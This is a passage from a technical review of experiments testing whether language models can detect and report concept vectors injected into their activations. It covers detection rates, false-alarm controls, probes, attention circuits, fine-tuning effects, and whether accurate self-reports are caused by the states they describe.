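This result also suggests a possible weakness in Lindsey's check, which counted answers rather than measuring logits. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 3 logits on the question about injected thoughts and by 10 on the question about breathing underwater. An injection that raises "yes" by 4 on both will change the first answer but not the second, so the check won't detect the bias. Comparing logits would show whether this happened, but outsiders can't do that with Claude.

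Hahami and colleagues then used a task in which saying "yes" doesn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector over one of them and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They moved the injection through all ten positions without changing the text, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the words. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that a general difference between altered and unaltered inputs is less of a problem when the model has to locate the change.

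Both abilities fell to chance when the injection came after the first ten or so layers. In those early layers, adding a vector to a word's activations may be much like replacing the word with a strange one. Llama might find the altered sentence the same way it would find one with a bizarre word in it. That would be a modest ability, though it would still depend on the model's activations.

The prompt also stated that one of the sentences had an injected thought, so Llama never had to decide whether there was one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested detection and location together by letting models choose one of ten positions or report no intervention. In three families of models, they traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The first group, in the middle layers,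 influences whether the model reports a change, and the second, in a later layer, helps select the position. Altering the first group could stop a model from reporting a position even when the second group still carried that information.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others, and ran more than 60,000 injection trials on Qwen alone.

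| | Detection, worst to best layer | Correct concept, worst to best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen detected more than half of the injections at layer 30 but only 3.6% at layer 80, so a tester who injected only at layer 80 would conclude that it can hardly detect anything. There were far fewer sham trials than injections. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing no false alarms in 30 sham trials. False alarms at that rate could not explain the result at layer 30, but they could explain the 3.6% at layer 80, which may not be real detection.

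When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is. The models then guess, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their own behaviour.

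On this view, when a model does name the right concept, it is because the vector keeps pushing it towards the word. Three further experiments support this:

- When the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept itself ("Bread."), correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. False alarms stayed at zero.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen's reply, detection hardly changed, but at layers 50 to 90 the concept appeared in the reply much less often.
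- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

(Qwen's detection rates without the opening word don't match between the first experiment and the one with "Bread.", so the changes are safer to rely on than the levels.)

If they are right, Lindsey's success criterion combines how well a model detects injections with how easily an injection pushes it towards a word. A model could then score higher by becoming easier to push, without getting better at detection.

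### What else will an injected model agree to?

These larger models showed little sign of a general "yes" bias on ordinary questions whose answer is "no". There were exceptions, such as Qwen claiming a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time under injection, which seems related to the apples. Lederman and Mahowald also checked the probabilities behind the answers and found that, at most layers, an injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on these questions. The bias in Llama 3.1 8B therefore doesn't seem to extend to the larger models.

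Questions that resembled the original prompt were more of a problem. In one, the researcher claimed they could give the model the sensation of having hands, and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it felt any hands. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

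These rates were lower than the rate for the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the models detect something. But the result looks weaker if we count such answers as false alarms. As a rough illustration, take Qwen's average hit rate of 53.9% at layer 30. With a false-alarm rate of about 2%, a cautious reading of no false alarms in 30 trials, d′ is 2.2. If we use the 29% from the question about hands instead, d′ falls to 0.65.

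In the most troubling control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that model. The models had no evidence either way. Yet at many layers, injecting a thought into Qwen or Llama made it say "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself.

At some early layers, the models said "yes" much more often when asked about themselves than when asked about another model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. However, the prompt about another model was much longer because it included the transcript. When they put the question about Qwen itself into the same long format, detection at the early layers fell to a similar level, so the gap seemed to come from the length of the prompt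 rather than its subject.

They then tried a short prompt that asked Qwen about injections into a model called Chat. Qwen said "yes" far more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than when asked about itself. They still see some support for direct access but are less confident in it. The result also affects their experiment on the timing of guesses, which used layers where Qwen rarely said "yes" about another model. Qwen may have rarely said "yes" there only because the prompt was long.

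### How filtering and grading shape the rates

Strong injections often produce gibberish, and how a study counts it can change the detection rate tenfold. Suppose 100 injections lead to 10 coherent replies, four of which claim to detect a thought. Lindsey counts incoherent replies as failures, so the rate would be at most 4%. Lederman and Mahowald exclude them, so the rate would be 40%. They accepted settings where as few as 5% of replies were coherent, so the rates at some late layers are based on a small and unusual share of the trials.

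The study also left out Llama's results at strengths of 3 to 6, because detection there stayed below 25% even at the best layer. This is understandable in a study of how detection works, since there was little detection to study. But the 31.7% is then an average over strengths selected partly for high detection, so it shouldn't be read as Llama's typical rate.

The AI grader matters most for the claim about wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku and told it to be very lenient, marking a guess wrong only if its meaning had no connection to the injected concept. For example, "hamburger" would count as correct for "food". The wrong guesses were therefore bound to look unrelated to the concept, because the grader counted near misses as correct.

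This doesn't explain the result away, because even with the lenient grader, correct naming never exceeded 13.9% at any layer. At layer 30, where Qwen detected 53.9% of injections, it must have given an unrelated guess or no clear guess in most of those cases. A grader with a separate category for near misses would better measure how well the models can identify the injected content.

### An obsession that comes from the prompt

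Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect injections in particular or anything odd. In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual on the same trials in which the researcher alters them, so the two explanations predict the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the oddness came from the text. They left the activations alone and told the model, in a long prompt, that it was obsessed with some concept, that everything was about that concept, and that every reply had to mention it.

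The researchers first gave models two options, injection or no injection, and looked for the layer and injection strength at which each model did best. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of very few false alarms and a reasonable number of hits, but they also classified obsession prompts as injections. The table shows how often three other models reported an injection.

| | Nothing done | Real injection | Obsession prompt |
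|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after an obsession prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 8B reported one almost equally often in both cases. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, so its results can't show how models tell the two apart.

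With only two options, a model might reasonably classify the obsession prompt as putting a thought into its mind, so Singh and colleagues added a third, prompt manipulation. Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B still couldn't distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, which is wrong but doesn't show that it confuses prompts with injections. Llama 3.1 70B was near chance and chose injection too often.

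Llama 3.1 70B did somewhat better with a second wording, laid out as a conversation:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsession prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model labelled real injections "prompt manipulation" nearly as often as "injection". Still, it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after an obsession prompt, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. This is partly because it was more likely to report any intervention at all after a real injection. Among trials where it reported some intervention, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after an obsession prompt. The remaining difference could be a weak sign that the model can tell the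 two apart, though the figures come from the setting where it did best and varied a lot between concepts.

The model can also read the obsession prompt, so when "You are obsessed with sushi" appears just before a question about prompt manipulation, it can work out the answer without introspection. A model that gets this wrong may not have understood the options, in which case its answers are little evidence of whether it has access to its activations. The experiment is good evidence that "yes" in Lindsey's test needn't mean "someone altered my activations", but weaker evidence that models can't make the distinction. Singh and colleagues think models could probably learn to make it with training.

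Singh and colleagues say that even passing the test wouldn't demonstrate introspection, since a model might pass by using something like the norm-threshold rule. A model that fails might still be able to introspect, because it could represent its own states accurately without knowing whether they came from the prompt or from an experimenter, just as someone can know that they have a tune in their head without knowing where they heard it.

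### The circuit behind "yes"

Macar and colleagues respond to the doubters by studying how models produce these answers. In their tests with 500 concepts, Gemma 3 27B had a detection rate of about 39% and no false alarms. Singh and colleagues found a detection rate of only 11% in the same model. The teams used different layers and prompts. The required answer format may also matter, because Singh and colleagues made the model start its answer with a number, and Macar and colleagues found that requiring a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma.

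Other changes of wording mattered less. The model still detected injections when the prompt said that they were rare, or set a penalty for mentioning any concept. But there were more false alarms and fewer hits when the prompt described injections as "strong associations", or when it didn't mention them and just asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

The evidence against a simple "yes" bias comes from adding opposite vectors, such as the vector for bread minus the vector for justice, and the reverse. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both vectors caused a "yes" in 23.3% of cases. If detection depended only on how far an injection pushes the activations in one "yes" direction, at most one of the two should cause a "yes", because they push in opposite directions. A single direction explains part of the variation between concepts, but not all of it.

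Macar and colleagues then traced the model's answer to two kinds of feature. "Gate" features in the later layers are most active when nothing has been injected, and they make the model more likely to answer "No". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to different kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gate features, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

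To test this, the researchers kept the injection but reset the 200 strongest gates to their values without it, which cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injection trial into a run with no injection made the model claim to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. When the researchers made the model start its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates had much less effect on whether it could name the concept. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detection and naming are largely separate.

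The circuit is more elaborate than a general push towards "yes", but it is still an anomaly detector, which is what Singh and colleagues say the models have. Giving Gemma the obsession prompts and measuring the same gates would test whether the circuit responds to oddness from any source. If the prompts turn the gates down in the same way, it does. If they don't, Gemma must report injections after obsession prompts for some other reason, and the circuit may be more specific than Gemma's answers suggest.

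The gates seem to develop after pretraining, the stage in which a model only learns to predict text. Before any further training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of sham trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its d′ was roughly zero. OLMo's developers publish versions from each stage of training, which shows when the false alarms stopped. They remained after the model was trained to imitate good responses and disappeared only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

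Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the trained Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, because training a model to deny having thoughts might also suppress its reports of injections. At an injection strength of 2, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The change may have lowered the model's threshold for saying "yes" without giving it better evidence of an injection. d′ was 1.8 after the change, and it would have been about the same before if the true false-alarm rate was then 0.1% rather than the measured 0%.

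A change in willingness is less likely to explain their other result. They used examples of correct answers for 400 concepts to train a single vector, which they added to the model on every trial. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. The activations must therefore contain much clearer evidence of the injection than Gemma's ordinary answers show.

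## Does a failed report show that the model lacks the information?

A model may deny detecting an injection for several reasons. The injection may have left no usable trace in the activations, or it may have left one that changes the model's other behaviour but not its answer to this question. The activations may also contain good evidence of the injection while the model still answers "no", as seemed to happen with Gemma before Macar and colleagues added their trained vector.

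It therefore helps to distinguish whether the activations contain the information, whether the information affects behaviour, and whether the model can report it. If a researcher injects the vector for "bread", a probe might detect it in the activations, and the model might recommend more bakeries when asked for weekend plans. The model might still report no injected thought.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour and researchers could still decode it from the activations where the model forms its answer. The model could also learn to name the state without error. But no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

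### Ferrara's test of eight models

Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each test started with an ordinary benchmark item, such as an exam question. Ferrara altered the model's activations, usually at layer 16, then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. The changes mostly scaled or erased activations instead of adding a concept, so there was usually no concept to name. For comparison, Ferrara ran sham trials and trials with a random vector meant to disturb the model's output as much as the main intervention did.

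In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials, the models' reports had an AUC of about 0.5007. The models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often after a real intervention than after a sham. Another set of tests on three models varied the layer, the component and the benchmark, and the reports were still no better than chance.

Some models gave nearly the same answers with or without an intervention. In the tests run on all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on every readable trial. Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of intervention trials and 90% of sham trials.

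### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to find it. In a very large study, even a difference too small to be useful can be significant. For example, Ferrara's pooled d′ was only 0.0039, but its 95% interval, from 0.0017 to 0.0062, excluded zero.

Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which asks whether an effect is smaller than some margin. The researcher tests whether the AUC could be above 0.5 by at least the margin, and whether it could be below 0.5 by at least the margin. If the data reject both, the AUC must be close to 0.5. Rather than choose a margin in advance, Ferrara calculated the smallest one the data could support:

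Smallest margin = (AUC − 0.5) + z × standard error

Here z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level and larger for stricter ones. The AUC was 0.07 percentage points above 0.5, and the published results imply a standard error of about 0.02 points. The margin is therefore roughly 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.02 = 0.10 points. At a much stricter level (p < 0.0001), Ferrara's margin is 0.15 points, which puts the AUC below 0.5015.

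This bound applies only to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which produced all 11,216 pairs. In the tests on all eight models, no model had more than 94 usable pairs, and the individual AUCs ranged from 0.417 to 0.527. Answers that hardly vary can also produce a narrow bound. If a model outputs "no" 10,000 times, its AUC is exactly 0.5, with no sampling error, whatever its activations contain. The test shows that these two models' answers were useless for detecting the intervention, but it doesn't show how close the models came to detecting it.

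Some of the failures may come from answer formats and length limits rather than a lack of introspection. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave a readable report on only about one trial in seven, and DeepSeek's reasoning often ran past the length limit before it reached an answer. Ferrara also required a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues had found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma. The d′ of 0.0039 excludes unreadable answers. Counting them as no evidence of a change lowers it to −0.122, because answers were unreadable more often after an intervention.

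### Was there anything to report?

Ferrara trained linear probes to tell intervention trials from sham trials in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. On 48 new sets of activations, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75% for Mistral, compared with 50% by chance. Probes at later layers made no errors, although with only 48 cases the true error rate could be as high as 6%. So the activations of these two models contained the information.

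To check that the test could recognise a successful report, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 examples with an intervention and 400 without. The copy then correctly classified all of 100 new interventions and 100 sham trials. These results would make d′ infinite, so Ferrara replaced the hit rate of 100% with 99.5% and the false-alarm rate of 0% with 0.5%, which gives d′ = 2.576 − (−2.576) = 5.15.

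The copy's success shows that the test can register a correct report. It is weaker evidence that Qwen could have learned to report the changes it missed, because the copy learned to detect a different change, in which a random vector replaced the activations at the first three tokens.

Even without this training, Qwen's confidence gave some indication of whether an intervention had occurred. It denied any change on all 94 readable intervention trials and all 96 readable sham trials, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.647. This could mean that the model had partly registered the change, or that the intervention made it less sure of everything. Asking how confident it was about an unrelated fact would help distinguish these explanations. No other model showed a clear effect, though GLM-4-9B's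 confidence weakly suggested one.

### Controls that only partly worked

Ferrara acknowledges that some of the planned controls were incomplete. The random vectors were supposed to change the model's output probabilities as much as the main intervention did. Their effect came within about 1% of the target for Qwen2.5-7B but overshot it by about 40% for Mistral. For the other six models, Ferrara matched only the size of the vector, which doesn't ensure an equal effect.

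The design also called for the best of three outside observers who saw only the text, but the main tests used only the weakest, an unaltered copy of the same model. The "delayed" test withheld the earlier context without adding a delay, and the test for unprompted reports produced no usable pairs. These gaps would matter more if the models had passed, because the controls are mainly meant to rule out false successes.

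But the random vectors also make the negative result less clear. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 6.7% of intervention trials and 4.5% of sham trials, but on 38% of trials with a random vector. If we treat the random vector as the intervention, comparing it with the sham trials gives a d′ of about 1.4. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B also reported changes more often after random vectors than after the main intervention. Ferrara takes this as a response to general disturbance, though it could also be a bias towards "yes". Still, a random vector also changes the model's computation, so these models' reports depended at least partly on their activations. A different main intervention might have led to a different main conclusion.

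### Finding an altered sentence during training

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, by Dustin Rubin and colleagues, tracks both the information in the model and the model's reports of it during the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B.

The researchers show the model nine short sentences, warn that one or more may have been altered "from the inside", and ask which one was. To alter a sentence, they add a concept vector or a random vector to every word of it, at four times the size of typical activations in the layer where they add it. They take the digit to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. They also train a probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

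| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The early failure is weak evidence about introspection. After 8.4 billion tokens, the model had completed only about 0.15% of the first stage of pretraining, and it probably couldn't follow the instructions. Asking it which sentence mentions a dog would show whether it could do this kind of task at all. The probe had learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples.

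The finished model's results are more informative. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut its accuracy by more than half, so a tester who tried only layer 6 would have badly underestimated what it could report. But Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after looking at many others, and the finished model was most accurate there, so the 89.6% is close to a best case. An injection at layer 0 may also, again, be much like a strange word.

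The researchers then found that the probe worked in the untrained OLMo, where it located the sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they trained it on shuffled labels. They repeated the test in three other networks with random parameters, using twice the injection strength and no question in the prompt. Probes were right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. When the researchers stopped later text from attending to the altered sentence, the trace disappeared. They don't compare these figures with the trained model's because a probe on that model scored about 14% even with no injection, which they couldn't explain.

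An untrained network can't report anything, and nobody would say that it knows which sentence changed but can't express it. It contains a trace of the change because the architecture carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Ferrara's conclusion that the failure lies "in the path from internal state to verbal report" is correct in that the information existed before the model answered, but almost any network of this kind may contain such information. Finding it with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge it fails to put into words.

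### A "yes" that doesn't reach the output

A signal inside the model for the answer itself would be stronger evidence of hidden knowledge. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. They fixed the text in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words.

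One experiment measured the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of sampling an answer. With a plain question, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect in sampled answers. Adding a document that explained how a transformer might access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If we treat these averages as answer rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to 2.2, which means the document made "yes" a better indicator of an injection as well as more likely overall. However, a model that gave "yes" a 39.9% probability and "no" the rest would always answer "no" at temperature 0.

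To see where the signal arose, the researchers used a logit lens, which calculates the next-word probabilities that an earlier layer's activations would produce if they came from the last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This suggests that the final layers suppress a detection, but the researchers didn't test this by altering those layers, and a logit lens reading doesn't count as an answer from the model.

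The signal also included some information about which concept the researchers had injected. They showed the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read the probabilities of the digits at layer 62. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and the readings provided up to 1.66 bits. "Programming" was almost always correct, while "cats" and "bread" never were. A general bias towards "yes" can't explain this, but the injected concept might have persisted in the activations and influenced the choice of digit without the model recognising that anyone had put it there.

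Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 50.1% to 84% across 24 prompts on an equal mix of injection and control trials. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included meaningless filler text instead of the document. In Llama 3.3 70B, adding the document to the plain question lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the false-alarm rate rose to 97%. The same document can therefore help one model report injections and lead another to agree indiscriminately.

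Results on the control questions were also mixed. Injections barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several of the prompts, this rise was larger than the rise on the question about injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore claim only that the model carries information about the intervention, not that it monitors its own states.

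### Does training reveal an ability or install one?

Training a model to report injections might change how clearly its activations represent the injection, how later layers use that information, or only how readily the model says "yes". If a model learns to report injections after a little training, that therefore doesn't show it could do so all along.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained three Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injected concept. The table shows the models' accuracy on new concepts, both as an average over many layers and injection strengths and at the best combination of layer and strength. Chance accuracy is 10%.

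| Model | Average before | Average after | Best before | Best after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes training as "unlocking" a latent capacity. That fits the two larger models, which could already do the task perfectly under some conditions and learned to do it under more. It fits the smallest model less well, because that model hadn't scored above 15.4% in any setting before training. Its activations probably held a trace of the injection, as even an untrained network's do, but it seems to have learned from training how to turn that trace into an answer. When the researchers trained it on random vectors instead of concepts, its average reached only 14.9%, so the concept training didn't simply teach it to notice any change.

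They also report that the training transferred to a different task, in which the model has to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Llama 1B's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The untrained model's score was well below chance. The researchers swapped the two strengths in every pair, so a model that always chose the first sentence would get 50%. A score of 30.2% suggests that the untrained model's answers did depend on the injection, but in the wrong direction, and reversing them would have given about 70%.

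Fine-tuning can produce much larger gains. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts. The models' detection rates for new concepts rose from 0–8% to 43–95.5%, with no false alarms. However, Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

This detector was also narrow. It usually recognised vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, even if they were computed another way, but almost never those that pointed elsewhere. This is evidence against a general ability to notice interference. However, an eighth of the training examples used random vectors as a contrast to real concepts, so the models may have learned to ignore unfamiliar directions.

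Macar and colleagues trained a vector that left most of Gemma's existing circuit in place, so they conclude that the vector mainly brought out an ability the model already had. But the circuit seems to come from post-training, since the gates responded much more weakly to injections in the base model.

Before preference training, OLMo reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often on injection trials than on sham trials. Training on only 5,000 pairs of better and worse responses reversed this difference, and the model then reported injections 14.4 points more often on injection trials than on sham trials. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject, so the pairs probably did not teach the model about injections directly.

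The base model that Rubin and colleagues tested had no such post-training, but it could still locate an altered sentence. Post-training may therefore teach a model to reliably say "no" when nothing has happened, while some ability to use the trace develops earlier. Because the abilities needed for the task seem to develop at different times, we can't describe the whole process as either revealing or installing introspection.

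### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can use any pattern that separates the trials, including patterns that play no part in the model's answers. For example, it might rely on a side effect of the injection that later layers don't use.

Macar and colleagues found that removing the 200 features that pushed Gemma's output most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection, even though these features seemed likely to be the source of its reports. Resetting the gates, however, cut detection sharply. To test a probe in the same way, a researcher could erase the pattern it uses and check whether correct reports become rarer. If the model makes no correct reports, like Ferrara's Qwen2.5-7B, the researcher could instead add the pattern on sham trials and see whether the model's confidence falls as it does after a real intervention.

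A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information either. Some of Rubin and colleagues' probes worked on new numbered sentences but performed no better than chance when the researchers removed the numbering. The information might still have been in the activations, in a form those probes hadn't been trained to detect.

A trained model that reports an injection may not be using the signal that was there before training. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma, successive layers turned different concept vectors towards a shared direction. Adding the predicted result of this process directly to the last layer produced as many detections as a full injection. The original Gemma also transformed the vectors predictably, so information about the injection reached its last layer. But the trained model did not report an injection when the researchers gave it the original model's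 version of that signal.

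## Is a true report caused by the state it describes?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of cautious investment choices and then asks how it feels about risk. The model replies that it is cautious, which is true. The training might have made the model cautious, and that caution might have caused the reply. But the training could also have produced the caution and the reply separately, without the caution having any effect on the reply.

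Under either diagram, a second copy that the company trains on reckless choices will say it is reckless. Both copies' reports match their behaviour either way, so the match can't show which diagram is right. If someone later made the first copy reckless without retraining it to describe itself, its reply would change only under the first diagram.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) named the second pattern "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They argue that it threatens any test in which a researcher changes a model's state through training, injection or the prompt, and then asks the model about that state. For example, adding the hint "the answer is B" to a question may change the model's answer. But the model can read the hint and guess that it had an influence, without any access to how it reached the answer.

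A report that isn't caused by the state it describes fails Lindsey's grounding requirement even when it is accurate. Morris and Plunkett think this matters for safety because a stored sentence like "I am cautious" may stop being true in situations that the training didn't cover. They compare a model repeating such a sentence to a person who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and correctly guesses that they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). The person hasn't noticed themselves using it.

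### Does detecting an injection avoid the problem?

To rule out a bypass, Morris and Plunkett look for an intervention that could plausibly lead to a true report only by creating the state the report describes. They originally thought that Lindsey's injections met this condition. A vector for text in capital letters is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so it is hard to see how it could directly make a model say that it detects an injection. Naming the injected concept is much weaker evidence, since a vector for "bread" can directly make the model say "bread".

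A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post disagreed, comparing the model to a playwright who will win a $1,000 bet by working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright can win by having the patient see an aardvark, and the patient's first word will be "yes". An injection might likewise give a model a reason to mention bread. Saying "yes" to the question about injected thoughts is a natural way to do that, and it doesn't require the model to recognize that anything has happened. Morris and Plunkett added a note to the post accepting that detection might not avoid the problem.

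Lindsey's follow-up test addressed this objection by letting the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The commenter accepted the similar success rate as decent evidence but wanted more experiments. Another suggestion in the discussion was to tell the model that any injected thoughts will be about volcanoes, for example, and then inject "bread". If the injection only makes the model more likely to mention bread, the model should say "no", because "yes" would commit it to talking about volcanoes. But a model that did notice the thought about bread might also say "no", since it noticed nothing about volcanoes, so only a "yes" would be very informative.

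Results from open models also count against the explanation that a model says "yes" because doing so leads to talk about the injected concept. Gemma still detected injections when Macar and colleagues penalised any mention of a concept. Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses were usually "apple", but under this explanation a model injected with "bread" should go on to talk about bread.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations can account for much of the apparent evidence for introspection. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the most promising closed models, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

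A tester can also check grounding by keeping the state fixed and changing something else. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad intervened on emotion-like states in three open models. When the solved examples in the prompt came from the wrong source, the models' reports shifted towards that source's answers, even though the intervention was the same. Explicitly tying the question to the mechanism reduced the shift. The reports therefore depended at least partly on the examples, which a tester would have missed without varying them.

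### Training in a disposition

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The training data never described the tendency and the later prompts gave no hint of it, but the models could report it with significant accuracy.

The training examples contained no sentence like "GPT-4o is risk-seeking", so the models can't have been repeating one. But as Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability*, the training that made a model seek risk may also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking. This could easily happen because, in human writing, people who make bold choices tend to describe themselves as bold, so training that makes bold choices more likely may also make bold self-descriptions more likely. Betley and colleagues said it was unclear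 whether their result came from a direct causal link or from two effects of the same training.

Later work suggests that a very small change to a model is enough to make it report a trained behaviour accurately. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged, and its rank limits how many independent directions it can use. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes earlier findings that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer can produce accurate self-reports, and that adding one vector to the activations reproduces the full effect. The effects weaken when the behaviour appears only after a trigger. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes this self-awareness as a linear feature that is easy to adjust.

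A single vector can encode two separate lessons, because it can be the sum of two others, one that changes what the model does and one that changes what it says. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built such sums in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

The researchers worked with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two gambling games, deciding how many cards to flip or how far to pump up a balloon before stopping. In separate conversations, they answered questionnaires about their personality and willingness to take risks. The researchers added the same vector in both settings and counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random vectors. Each case in the table is one method tried on one model with one game or questionnaire.

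| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality types | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 cases | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |

The instructions seem to be an exception because they changed both self-reports and behaviour. But they kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, from the vectors. When the researchers combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-reports, behaviour and self-reports moved together. When they reversed one vector, the models' reports and actions pointed in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations.

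A model that becomes riskier and also says so may therefore have undergone two separate changes. This doesn't show that Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning worked this way, since nobody has separated the effects of that training. The vectors made from a model's own choices were also narrow, keeping only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them to the other game. They may represent something like "flip more cards" instead of a general taste for risk, and we wouldn't expect a tendency to flip more cards to affect a model's answers about investing.

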